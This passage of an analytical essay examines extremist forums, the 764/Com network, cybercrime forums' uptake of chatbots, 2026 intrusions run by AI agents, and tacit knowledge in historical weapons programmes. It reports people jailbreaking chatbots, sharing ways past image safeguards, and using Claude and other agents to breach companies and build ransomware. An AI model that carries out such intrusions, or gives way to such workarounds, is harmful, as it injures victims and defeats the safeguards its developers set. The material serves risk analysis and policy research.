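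About half of the users posted less as time went on, which fits poorly with the idea that a forum steadily makes its members more agitated. But one group of violent users posted more just before they left, mostly urging others to act. Violent users also devoted a larger share of their messages to such calls on the forum's busiest days, perhaps because more people were reading.

Scrivens and Chermak suggest that violent extremists keep quiet for fear of the police, while the prolific posters see themselves as thinkers who supply ideas for others to use. If they are right, a forum could mainly affect people who read a great deal and write almost nothing, and those people's posts would show little of the effect. But the researchers don't know when each user was violent or what kind of violence it was. Some may have stopped posting because they were in prison, and others may have taken part in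 street fights that had little to do with what they read.

In the posts that Scrivens analysed for GNET, the violent users did display terrorist symbols, slogans or heroes more often than the non-violent users, 61 times compared with 21, but the violent users wrote much less about ideology. Perhaps showing that they belonged mattered more to them than arguing for the cause.

### Feeling at one with a group

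Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a person's identity merges with the group's. In ordinary identification, someone thinks of himself as one member among many and his personal identity recedes, but a fused person keeps a strong sense of himself and experiences an attack on the group as an attack on him. *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants* explains that fusion can come from a belief in shared ancestry or from a shared experience that helped make people who they are. Researchers have studied it among terrorists, football hooligans, Cameroonian farmers and Indonesian Islamists.

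*Is There a Language of Terrorists?* (Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse, 2022) tested a theory that fusion leads to violence when the group seems to be under threat, particularly if its norms condone violence. The researchers compared 15 political texts: nine by people who carried out or helped plan extreme violence, three by non-violent extremists, and three by moderates, including Martin Luther King. They treated words such as "brothers" and "our blood" as signs of fusion. Eight of the nine violent authors used this language about their own group. By the researchers' count, none of the other six texts did, except when referring to all humanity. Eight of the violent authors also described a threat to their group's existence, but so did two of the three non-violent extremists.

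Fusion therefore distinguished the violent authors better than fear did, but the result is fragile. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the non-violent extremists, wrote of a "brotherhood of Islâm", which sounds like kinship language. Counting it would change the result for non-violent extremists from none of three to one of three. Far-right attackers have also read and copied one another's manifestos, so their texts are not independent examples. Many trade unionists and churchgoers call each other brother without wanting to hurt anyone.

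The theory could still help explain lone actors, because a person may feel fused with people he has never met. The man who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, in 2019 called the anonymous users of an online message board his brothers. In an interview with Research Live, the researchers said even a loose online community can produce fusion. But they thought misogynist incel attackers might be an important exception, since these men are often loners who feel at war with all of humanity.

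### What happens when a forum closes

If belonging to an extremist forum makes people more willing to attack, closing the forum might prevent violence, but it might also drive the most committed members somewhere worse.

The best evidence on what happens when hateful communities lose reach comes from *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), in which Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's 2015 ban on two such communities. More of their members than expected left the site, and those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80 percent. The communities they moved to on Reddit did not become noticeably more hateful. The ban was a success for Reddit, but the researchers didn't track the people who left.

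In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/incels, to the separate websites their members set up. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. Users from r/The_Donald also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

Fascist Forge looks like a more extreme case of hardening, since the share of labels for preparing or encouraging violence was almost six times as high as on Iron March. But its administrators vetted newcomers and banned people who weren't extreme enough, and nobody knows why Iron March closed. Selection alone can also make a successor look worse. If a forum has 1,000 members, 100 of whom call for violence, and only those 100 and another 100 move to its replacement, the share calling for violence rises from 10 to 50 percent although nobody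 has changed. (The figures are invented.)

Attempts to replace Iron March continue. Fash Front appeared in 2025 and has 941 registered users, according to *New Neo-Nazi Web Forum “Fash Front” Reinvigorating Violent Accelerationist Movement*, from the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism. Iron March had 1,887 shortly before it disappeared. Although Fash Front has lost its web host and often goes offline, it has attracted former Iron March members and teenagers, and small neo-Nazi groups recruit there. *A Diachronic Cross-Platforms Analysis of Violent Extremist Language* found that violent language rose steadily over six years in the main incel spaces, as some closed and others opened. Without a comparison in which the forums stayed open, we can't tell whether the closures contributed to the rise.

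The loss of newcomers probably affects entry more than the worse language of those who remain. In the multiplicative model, a closure that halves the number of people interested would reduce attacks unless the share of them who become willing, persist and succeed at least doubled. But none of these studies measured attacks, and a small group of hardened members could cause most of the harm.

### 764 and the Com

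The Com is a loose collection of online networks whose members commit crimes including hacking, extortion and violence. It includes 764, the network that pushes children into self-harm. Neves (2026) reports in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that cases connected with the Com have harmed or killed at least 5,040 people or organisations in the past five years, and that the true number is probably much higher.

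In April 2025 American prosecutors charged two alleged leaders of 764. The prosecutors said that members collected and traded recordings of abuse, and used them to recruit newcomers and keep their standing in the group. In most of the theories discussed so far, companions help someone towards a crime that he commits for some other reason, such as money or a political cause. Members of 764 seem to commit their crimes in large part to have a place in the group, which also helps them do it. If so, they would have much less reason to commit an act that no other member saw.

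David and Risius describe research on older extremist youth groups that also made newcomers break the law, both to prove their loyalty and to make it harder for them to leave. Those groups usually had some further aim, while many members of 764 appear to have none beyond cruelty and reputation. But this impression comes from prosecutors' accounts, not from a study of motives. Some members may want to hurt people anyway and value the network because it helps them find victims. Evidence that members keep offending in private after losing their audience would support this explanation, but no study has tracked whether they do.

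The Com also teaches criminal techniques, and it combines cruelty with technical skill more openly than most communities in this section. Neves describes a guide that has circulated there for years and covers financial crime, grooming and extortion. Members of well-known hacking groups also belong to violent networks within the Com, so someone who joins for the cruelty can meet people with technical skills.

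### Passing on advice about AI

Extremists also teach one another to use AI. According to Neves, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told supporters in June 2025 that AI was morally neutral and suggested tools. Jihadist channels on the messaging service Telegram have since published lessons in instalments, and Islamic State supporters have asked one another for help with "dark" language models, which people adapt or build for malicious use. Sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws don't bind them, share prompts and split the cost of chatbot subscriptions. Users of the message board 4chan tell one another how to get around safeguards so they can make sexual images of people without their consent.

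Some networks also sell finished tools. Neves found sellers in channels linked to the Com offering AI services for uncovering people's private details and for harassing them, sometimes free for new users. Using such a tool takes much less skill than building one. However, an advertisement doesn't show that a tool works or that anyone has bought it, and Neves doesn't say how many members use AI in these ways. Neves also judges that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals.

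These exchanges suggest that AI has not made the community unnecessary, since people still turn to one another to learn which model to use and what to do when it refuses. The exchanges also make refusals less effective against members of a group than against people on their own, who have to find workarounds themselves. If one member of a channel with 500 readers finds a way around a safeguard, the rest can learn it from him the same day.

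## Cybercrime forums before and after chatbots

Neves judges that extremists lag well behind cybercriminals in using AI, so its effects should show up sooner on hacking forums. Hacking is also the crime in which an AI model could replace the most skill, because nearly all the work happens on a computer. Researchers have archived more than fifteen years of posts from these forums, so they can compare how newcomers learned before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

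### Starting with computer games

The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on interviews with a small number of people whom British police had arrested or cautioned for computer crimes. Many had started on websites or forums about cheating at computer games or modifying them, and free, simple hacking tools made it easy to move from there into cybercrime, according to the BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*. The average suspect in the agency's cybercrime cases in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in its drugs cases, according to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*

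The agency concluded that young hackers wanted to beat a challenge and prove themselves to people online more than they wanted money. IT Pro's *Why young hackers turn to crime (it's not for money)* quotes one jailed hacker as saying, "It made me popular." But teenagers who want an audience are probably easier to catch than adults who work quietly for money, so the interviews may overstate how much popularity matters.

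The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) describes broadly the same routes, with more detail about the first step. An opponent knocks a player out of an online game by flooding his internet connection with traffic, which gamers call "booting". The player tries to find out what happened, discovers that websites sell such attacks, and buys one to get revenge. Young offenders often learned to use these services from videos before talking to anyone on a hacking forum. Some had no idea that booting was illegal, so they needed no group to justify breaking the law.

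Community seems to have mattered more for moving on to worse offences than for getting started. The agency judged that recognition and a sense of belonging were probably key reasons for this move, though it thought an interest in technology might be the main one. Of 67 young people involved in attacks of this kind, eight went on to more serious cybercrime. A video and a cheap service could be enough for entry, but even these beginners weren't isolated, because they played with people who knocked one another offline and treated it as part of the game.

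Thomas Holt, an American criminologist, has studied hackers' peers more systematically. In *Low Self-Control, Deviant Peer Associations, and Juvenile Cyberdeviance* (2012), Holt, Adam Bossler and David May surveyed American school pupils and found that low self-control and having friends who broke rules online were both associated with more online offending. Having such friends also strengthened the effect of low self-control. As with other surveys of friends, some of this could be because pupils who offend choose similar friends.

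In a 2011 study of college students, Bossler and George Burruss found that hackers who hadn't learned from others tended to have more self-control, presumably because working everything out alone takes patience. If that is right, people with neither helpful friends nor patience used to drop out, and an AI tutor could make the most difference for them.

### Services that replace skill

Many cybercriminals never acquire much skill, because they can buy what more skilled people produce. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes a very small core of people who find weaknesses in computer systems and a slightly larger group who build tools to exploit them. Many novices, known as "script kiddies" or "skids", use these tools without really understanding them. A still larger group has hardly any technical ability and buys services, runs scams or resells products.

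The history of Zeus, a program criminals used to steal banking details, shows how this market developed. After someone leaked Zeus publicly, anyone could get a copy, but many people found it too hard to use. Others began charging to set it up and maintain it, so customers could pay for the skill instead of learning it.

Collier and colleagues held eleven interview sessions with people who ran booter services, and searched forum posts for accounts of similar work. Most of the work was tedious. Providers kept servers running, answered complaints and found ways to get their money out, and they earned little of the respect that hackers give to technical brilliance. One former provider said "you learn nothing new", and many burned out. Much of the work that supports hacking lacks the excitement and status that draw people to it.

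Before chatbots, booter services had already made it so easy to knock a rival offline that an excellent AI teacher could have added very little. But this applies only where somebody sells what the offender wants. Breaking into a particular company still took skill or a connection to someone who had it.

Some of those connections were hard to make. The National Crime Agency found that the most sophisticated forums operated only in Russian, which shut out most British offenders. AI translation could lower that barrier. Even a model that refused every request about hacking could still translate an innocent-looking message to a new business partner.

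### What members did with AI up to 2025

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) was the first large study of how these communities took up AI. The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT" and "machine learning" in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. After removing discussions that began before November 2022, they had 97,895 threads, running to 10 December 2025.

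They chose threads for close reading in three ways. They took 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 after software had grouped the threads by topic, so that the sample covered a range of subjects. An AI model also sorted the whole collection and flagged 2,603 threads that seemed to concern "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Two researchers analysed the resulting 3,203 threads, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

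About a fifth of the threads the AI model flagged were irrelevant, and its finer labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, were almost always wrong, so the researchers didn't use those labels as measurements. They also warn that the flagged threads alone would have been misleading, because AI programming looked much more common in them than in the other two samples. Still, four-fifths of the threads they read closely came from the sample most likely to contain success stories, which makes the shortage of such stories more convincing.

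Beginners were enthusiastic about "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertised as free of restrictions. They asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned much from these products or used them to make anything that worked. People who said they had developed one famous example later admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. When beginners posted their own attempts to make malicious software with a chatbot, experienced members often mocked them.

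Forum members explained that a chatbot could write code, but if the code failed, a beginner didn't know which part had broken or what to ask next. Beginners lacked the tacit knowledge to use the explicit knowledge the chatbot had supplied.

People who could already program benefited more from the same tools. They asked a chatbot instead of searching for an error message or copying from a cheat sheet, though they had to check its answers. Most success stories came from legal jobs and hobbies. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability. Some forum members worried that relying on AI was making them worse programmers.

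Neither group much needed AI-written attack tools, because the forums were full of ready-made scripts. Sellers charged for scripts that worked well and often gave them away once they became less effective. For a beginner, a script that others had already tested was more useful than one that was hard to get from a chatbot and that he couldn't repair.

AI spread furthest in schemes that involved little hacking. Forum members used it to fill websites with text meant to attract advertising money, to write e-books for sale, and to help with romance fraud. These schemes often earned very little per page or per victim, and people had automated much of the work before chatbots. Members still reported doing a lot of editing by hand, and some complained that AI had flooded the market and reduced everyone's income.

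### Whether newcomers come for the company

Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers value community and identity as much as knowledge, so the danger of chatbots teaching people to hack has been exaggerated. They observed forum members discussing dark AI mainly as a shared enthusiasm, much as earlier beginners had bonded over buying hacking tools they barely used. Members also resented AI-written posts. One wrote, "I come here for human interaction," though the researchers altered his wording to protect his identity.

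This finding agrees with Sutherland's theory and the National Crime Agency's conclusion about belonging, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the study's other main findings. The researchers didn't ask newcomers what they valued, nor did they count newcomers' reasons for joining, which Lee and Knott did for Fascist Forge. Someone who hates reading AI-written posts may still learn from a chatbot in private. And even if newcomers do value company as much as knowledge, they might be able to offend without company.

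### The cost of getting around safeguards

Hughes and colleagues are sharply critical of the AI industry, but they report compelling evidence that safeguards work. Early on, forum members often got around the restrictions on mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that successful methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which were slower, generally much less capable and demanding to run.

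The researchers conclude that safeguards created enough friction to limit large-scale use, even though people could evade them. In a hypothetical case, a man who earns $200 a week from fake websites may well decide that it isn't worth spending five hours a week finding new ways around a chatbot's restrictions. A gang that makes $50,000 a week could easily pay someone to do it. Hughes and colleagues likewise say that safeguards can't deter motivated attackers.

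Sexual images of real people made without their consent are the best example. In 2023 a forum member was selling such images for only a dollar each, but customers still had to find a seller and trust him. In early 2026 the image generator Grok, which is built into the social network X, let any user create them with little effort, and the abuse became so widespread that people called for a ban on the platform. Removing those small obstacles seems to have made a large difference, as the videos did for car theft. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services to measure how well safeguards work, although competition and cheaper computing would also lower prices.

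The evidence for hacking is less direct. Complaints show that safeguards annoyed people and wasted their time, but not how many crimes people abandoned as a result. Some of those who complained may have gone back to ready-made scripts.

If beginners got little from chatbots partly because safeguards made the best ones refuse to help, their failures can't show that refusals are unnecessary. The unrestricted products don't settle whether refusals matter either, because at least one ran on a small, old model that was much weaker than the leading chatbots. The fairest reading is that beginners had little use for the AI they could easily get.

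### Who doesn't post

Open forums attract people who want to talk to others. If 600 people a year would once have joined a forum to learn hacking, and chatbots now taught 200 of them at home, the other 400 would still join. A researcher who read their posts would conclude that newcomers want company and that chatbots had changed little. Members did complain about falling traffic, which such a shift would cause, but they dated the decline from the mid-2010s, long before chatbots, and blamed Google's AI summaries for some of the recent losses. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see invitation-only groups or people who communicate only in private.

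Members who profit from a tool also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that anyone who had found a way to turn beginners into hackers could have gained money and prestige by sharing it, so guides and paid services should have appeared on the forums. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that sellers would say they had used AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a seller based in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and had offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. He seemed unable to build the difficult parts himself. His customers did not need to know how he had made it, and his advertisement could have looked like any other to people reading the forum.

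Another problem with inferring from this study that community matters more than knowledge is that beginners may have ignored chatbots because they already had easy access to knowledge through scripts, videos and paid services. If so, a lack of knowledge wasn't the bottleneck for common cybercrime, but that wouldn't mean community was. This explanation would also tell us little about harder crimes, for which nobody gives away a working script.

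The most serious limitation is the age of the data. The threads end in December 2025, and many of the discussions that Hughes and colleagues quote are from 2023 and 2024, when members mostly copied code from a chat window. The researchers acknowledged that a major innovation might appear in 2026.

### Intrusions by AI agents in 2026

An AI agent can carry out steps by itself, such as looking for a weakness, writing code to exploit it and trying again when the code fails. A beginner who uses one no longer has to work out which part of a program has broken, which many of the forum members had been unable to do.

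*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes the clearest case so far. Investigators at OALABS Research obtained the complete instructions that a young man in Ethiopia had given to his AI agents. The instructions were vague and full of mistakes, and Claude provided all the code. He had even carelessly asked the same agent to edit his CV, which gave his full name. Yet he accessed data from at least 14 companies, using commercial products whose makers train them to refuse such work. He also tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency.

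Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* summarises a similar case that the security company SOCRadar reported in November. A French speaker with little technical skill typed 1,801 instructions in ordinary language over nine days, and his AI agent attacked more than 50 banks, insurers and town halls. Investigators found 10 gigabytes of stolen data on his server.

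Other cases involve people who may already have had relevant skills. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, follows a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. They tried more than 1,200 sites and succeeded with roughly one in twelve, at about $50 per success. A typical break-in took around 23 hours. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long but included his preferred tactics, which suggests some experience. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, thought some of the agents' techniques were well beyond a script kiddie.

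A South Korean case allows a rough comparison of one offender before and after he started using AI agents. Police in Seoul arrested seven people over the theft of 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had studied arts and sport and said he had taught himself from videos and blogs. But he had also carried out mock attacks while working for a security company, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that he broke into 60 companies in the 44 days after he started using AI agents. That leaves about 30 victims for the previous year, so his rate rose roughly sixteenfold.

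These are police allegations, and he may also have been working longer hours by then, but the increase is so large that AI probably accounts for much of it. Seoul police said attacks on this scale used to take a whole hacking group. He was already a hacker, so this is volume uplift. Experienced ransomware criminals have used AI similarly, with a human approving its steps, in attacks that targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

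The market that Hughes and colleagues looked for and didn't find also seems to have arrived. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites the security company Bitsight, which found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums and a 67 percent rise in talk about AI agents. Forum members can now buy AI agents as a finished service, as they did with booters.

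Free tools are also spreading. The South Korean suspect had used one called Artex, which automates test attacks that companies normally pay experts to perform. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which Artex took over an outdated server for €2. Researchers have since counted 8,427 internet addresses with an exposed Artex control panel. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of them first appeared after the tool disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. The count may overstate the number of offenders, since one person can use several addresses and some may belong to legitimate testers. But taking down the original didn't stop people from installing copies.

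### How much the new cases change

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection, so it should be treated with caution. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, and they attribute this to incentives. Victims find it less embarrassing to be beaten by a skilled attacker than by a teenager with a downloaded script, and security companies can sell more if attackers seem formidable. The same incentives now encourage companies to emphasise AI. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports a forecast by the security company CrowdStrike that low-skilled hackers will become much more dangerous within a year. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security companies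 say a surge in AI-driven attacks has forced them to turn clients away, while others disagree.

Investigators are also more likely to find cases involving beginners. They discovered several because the hacker had left his instructions where others could read them, a mistake that careful professionals are less likely to make. Nobody knows how many other beginners gave an agent similar instructions and failed. The cases show that an unskilled person can now break into companies, but not how often this happens or how many of these people would otherwise have bought a service or joined a forum.

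Even with those reservations, the Ethiopian case alone is enough to show that a beginner no longer always needs to understand code before AI can help him much with hacking. The evidence up to 2025 had suggested that he did. Hughes and colleagues' findings remain the best account of what forum members did with earlier tools, but they are a poor guide to what a beginner can do with an agent in late 2026. A lack of technical knowledge is now less of a barrier to breaking into ordinary companies than it was a year ago, and refusals by the leading models have not reliably preserved that barrier.

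An intrusion doesn't pay by itself, however. The Ethiopian hacker failed to steal the cryptocurrency, and the South Korean group had to demand money from its victims, asking 38 of them for about $272,000 in total. Turning stolen data into cash usually means finding a buyer or moving a ransom payment without getting caught, and the booter providers whom Collier and colleagues interviewed had learned such methods partly from one another. A lack of contacts may therefore still limit how much money a beginner makes, but it matters much less to someone who breaks in out of curiosity or spite.

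## Histories of groups and individuals who tried to build complex weapons

An AI agent can now do most of a beginner's hacking, but building a complex weapon also takes physical labor, equipment and usually several people who can work together. In most past attempts, the builders were already willing and had some written instructions, so their histories show fairly directly how much they could do with instructions alone.

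### Kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when he looked at how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He compared the process to learning a language because it involved much more than collecting separate facts. His later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps because an expert is keeping it secret or doesn't realize that a beginner needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but the person can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from taking part in a society or a shared practice. Collins gives the example of a master baker in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers. A machine can take over much of the baker's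 work, but judging whether a loaf is good enough depends on standards that people share.

Collins believes people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but he currently sees no way to do this with collective knowledge. Learners can't easily tell the three kinds apart, because they usually come together and learners pick up all of them from someone who already has them. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) disputes the collective kind, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact.

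A chatbot should be most useful for relational knowledge, because it was trained on the writing of many specialists and a beginner can ask it about anything puzzling. It can't supply a secret that nobody published. Descriptions help much less with bodily skills. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading a physicist's explanation of how it stays upright.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, classifies tacit knowledge by who holds it. She describes personal knowledge as skill that someone builds up over years, partly without noticing. Communal knowledge belongs to a team, with no member having all of it, and tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisational knowledge lies in an institution's habits of working and reasoning. She concludes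 that no single person can have all the tacit knowledge a weapons programme needs.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) includes an example from ordinary science, which Philip Egert repeats in his review of the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). A team of influenza researchers spent ten years preparing an experiment and four years carrying it out, then described it in an eight-page article. Someone who had only the article would lack most of what the team had learned.

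If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, even a perfect tutor couldn't enable one person to do the work of a team. But large programmes need some of their communal knowledge only because they are large. A person working alone has less tacit knowledge than a state does, but he may also need less, because he doesn't have to coordinate departments or run a factory.

### Bomb manuals and training camps

Michael Kenney's doubts about online bomb-making instructions rest largely on interviews he held in 2007 with 88 people in Britain and Spain, including Islamic activists, former militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, Kenney (2008) used the Greek terms techne and mētis for two kinds of knowledge bombers need. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and can be set out step by step in a manual. Mētis is practical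 cunning that people gain through repeated practice and that varies from place to place. For a bomber, it includes a feel for the work and the ability to live and move around in a particular city without attracting attention.

Many manuals were unreliable even as techne, the technical knowledge that can be written down. Kenney spent most of a day going through several online bomb manuals with an explosives expert, who judged that for every recipe that worked, four or five were "complete rubbish". A beginner couldn't tell which recipes worked, and anyone with the expertise to tell would have had little need for the manual. Kenney stresses that this was a small sample.

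Kenney also mentions exceptions. The men who bombed Casablanca in 2003 and a Cairo bazaar in 2005 reportedly worked from downloaded instructions. He considered the destructive impact of such bombs limited, but that description doesn't fit the Casablanca attacks well, since they killed 45 people by his own count.

The failed attacks on London and Glasgow in 2007 fit his argument better, because the attackers had much more formal education than the London bombers of 2005 but less skill at making bombs. An intelligence analyst told Kenney that a bomber needs someone to help him "translate the recipe into action".

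Some of these training camps were modest, and might consist of a tent or two, or a walled house, with one trainer, an assistant and ten to twenty students. One trainee testified that everyone waited until the last day to fire their weapons to avoid alarming the neighbours. Two men later convicted of plotting to bomb targets around London reportedly received two days of bomb-making instruction.

Two days is too short to learn a craft that takes years, so if the course made a real difference, much of what the manuals left out was probably relational knowledge, which a competent teacher can explain or demonstrate. A chatbot might supply some of that too. However, police stopped this plot before the attack, so we don't know whether two days would have been enough.

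Lohmann's student thesis, *Jihad on Main Street*, examined 26 jihadist plots and attacks in the United States after September 2001. It also found that contact with established jihadist organisations and access to their camps helped explain why some plotters could build serious bombs. As with the plots that Hegghammer studied, the people who sought out this contact and training may have been the most determined to begin with.

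Training didn't always prepare attackers for the place where they had to operate. Kenney's shorter article of the same title for the National Institute of Justice (2010) describes two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots, but they struggled even to rent an apartment in California. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years and knew how to get by in the West.

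The group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 relied on contacts instead of technical skill. One of its leaders, a drug trafficker, obtained ready-made explosives through other criminals. Customers of booter services do much the same. In both cases, a lack of skill stops only people who don't know a supplier.

Kenney also points out that practice builds skill but is noisy and conspicuous, while people who don't practise make mistakes that police notice. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) suggests that jihadists had rarely used the internet for training because it didn't help them much. He was writing about static pages. An AI model with a good knowledge of science could spot some errors in a manual that a beginner would miss, which partly answers Kenney's objection, but the beginner would still have to practise.

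### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that even governments can lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. Physics textbooks would survive a long period of disarmament, but experienced designers would eventually die. If they had trained no successors, later scientists would have to rediscover much of the practical skill, almost as if inventing the bomb again.

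The history of the first copies supports this. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the two sociologists, recounts how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority. They set out to copy the American bomb, and it took them four years, slightly longer than the original.

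Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce the nuclear material in a country wrecked by war, rather than from a lack of tacit knowledge. Britain is a better example in one respect, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Britain still took longer than the United States had and ended up with a noticeably different design. Its scientists had brought home their own knowledge, but they no longer had the thousands of engineers and technicians who had worked alongside them.

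MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers. By then the laboratories used computer programs of up to a million lines to help with design, but the designers insisted that the programs couldn't replace human judgement. They may well have been right, though few experts in any field would say otherwise about their own work.

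An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but only on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people who took shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. For a small group, obtaining the nuclear material is probably a much bigger obstacle than any gap in knowledge, explicit or tacit.

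### The move to Stepnogorsk

Biological weapons don't depend on a rare metal that only a few governments can produce, so skill should matter more. The best evidence that it does comes from a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union moved its work on an anthrax weapon there after a military institute in the Russian city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

The staff at Stepnogorsk had samples and extensive written instructions from the weapon's designers, as well as state backing. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, they still couldn't produce the weapon until a team of the original scientists came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. She adds that the Soviet smallpox weapon also went into production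 only after its designers came to help.

Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* also examined a former production facility in Kazakhstan. She concluded that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure aren't enough to produce a militarily useful biological weapon, because some of the necessary skill existed only in the experience of the people who had done the work.

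Stepnogorsk is a better test of tacit knowledge than most of the terrorist cases because the staff's motives and the state's approval stayed much the same throughout. The documents that arrived first weren't enough, and production succeeded after specialists came from Sverdlovsk. However, NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that equipment moved with the specialists between 1984 and 1987, so some of the improvement could have come from the equipment.

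A more serious difficulty is that the Soviet army wanted a reliable weapon in industrial quantities, while a terrorist could settle for much less and might still kill a great many people. The political scientist Jacques Hymans makes this criticism in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, complaining that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success in her book. The accident at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city, even though, by her account, the Soviet Union began large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon only in the late 1980s.

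### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that grew out of a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes an organisation with almost everything a community can provide. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

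About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes themselves. They began by secretly disposing of the body of a follower who died in an accident, then killed a friend of his who wanted to leave. Bleek thinks each crime made the next easier and made it harder for anyone to back out. In terms of the multiplicative model, the group's interest, willingness and persistence were all about as high as they could be.

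The cult also had scientists. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Yet the material it released in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed nobody. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concludes that because the group failed despite its impressive resources and high motivation, biological attacks may be far harder than many people had claimed.

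Bleek draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study based partly on interviews with imprisoned members. He thinks the cult probably never obtained an agent that could have hurt anyone, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at one of several later stages. The head of the programme was not a microbiologist and lacked practical experience with the kind of organism the cult had chosen. The cult evidently found nobody among Asahara's 10,000 followers who could make up for that.

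A devoted community therefore does not make up for a lack of competence, and in Aum's case it may have made the group less competent. Aum's leaders pursued Asahara's whims and had short attention spans. Members travelled to Serbia to look into earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid. According to Egert's review, it also lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for secrecy. Because the cult killed people for trying to leave, members also had reason to fear telling Asahara that a weapon didn't work.

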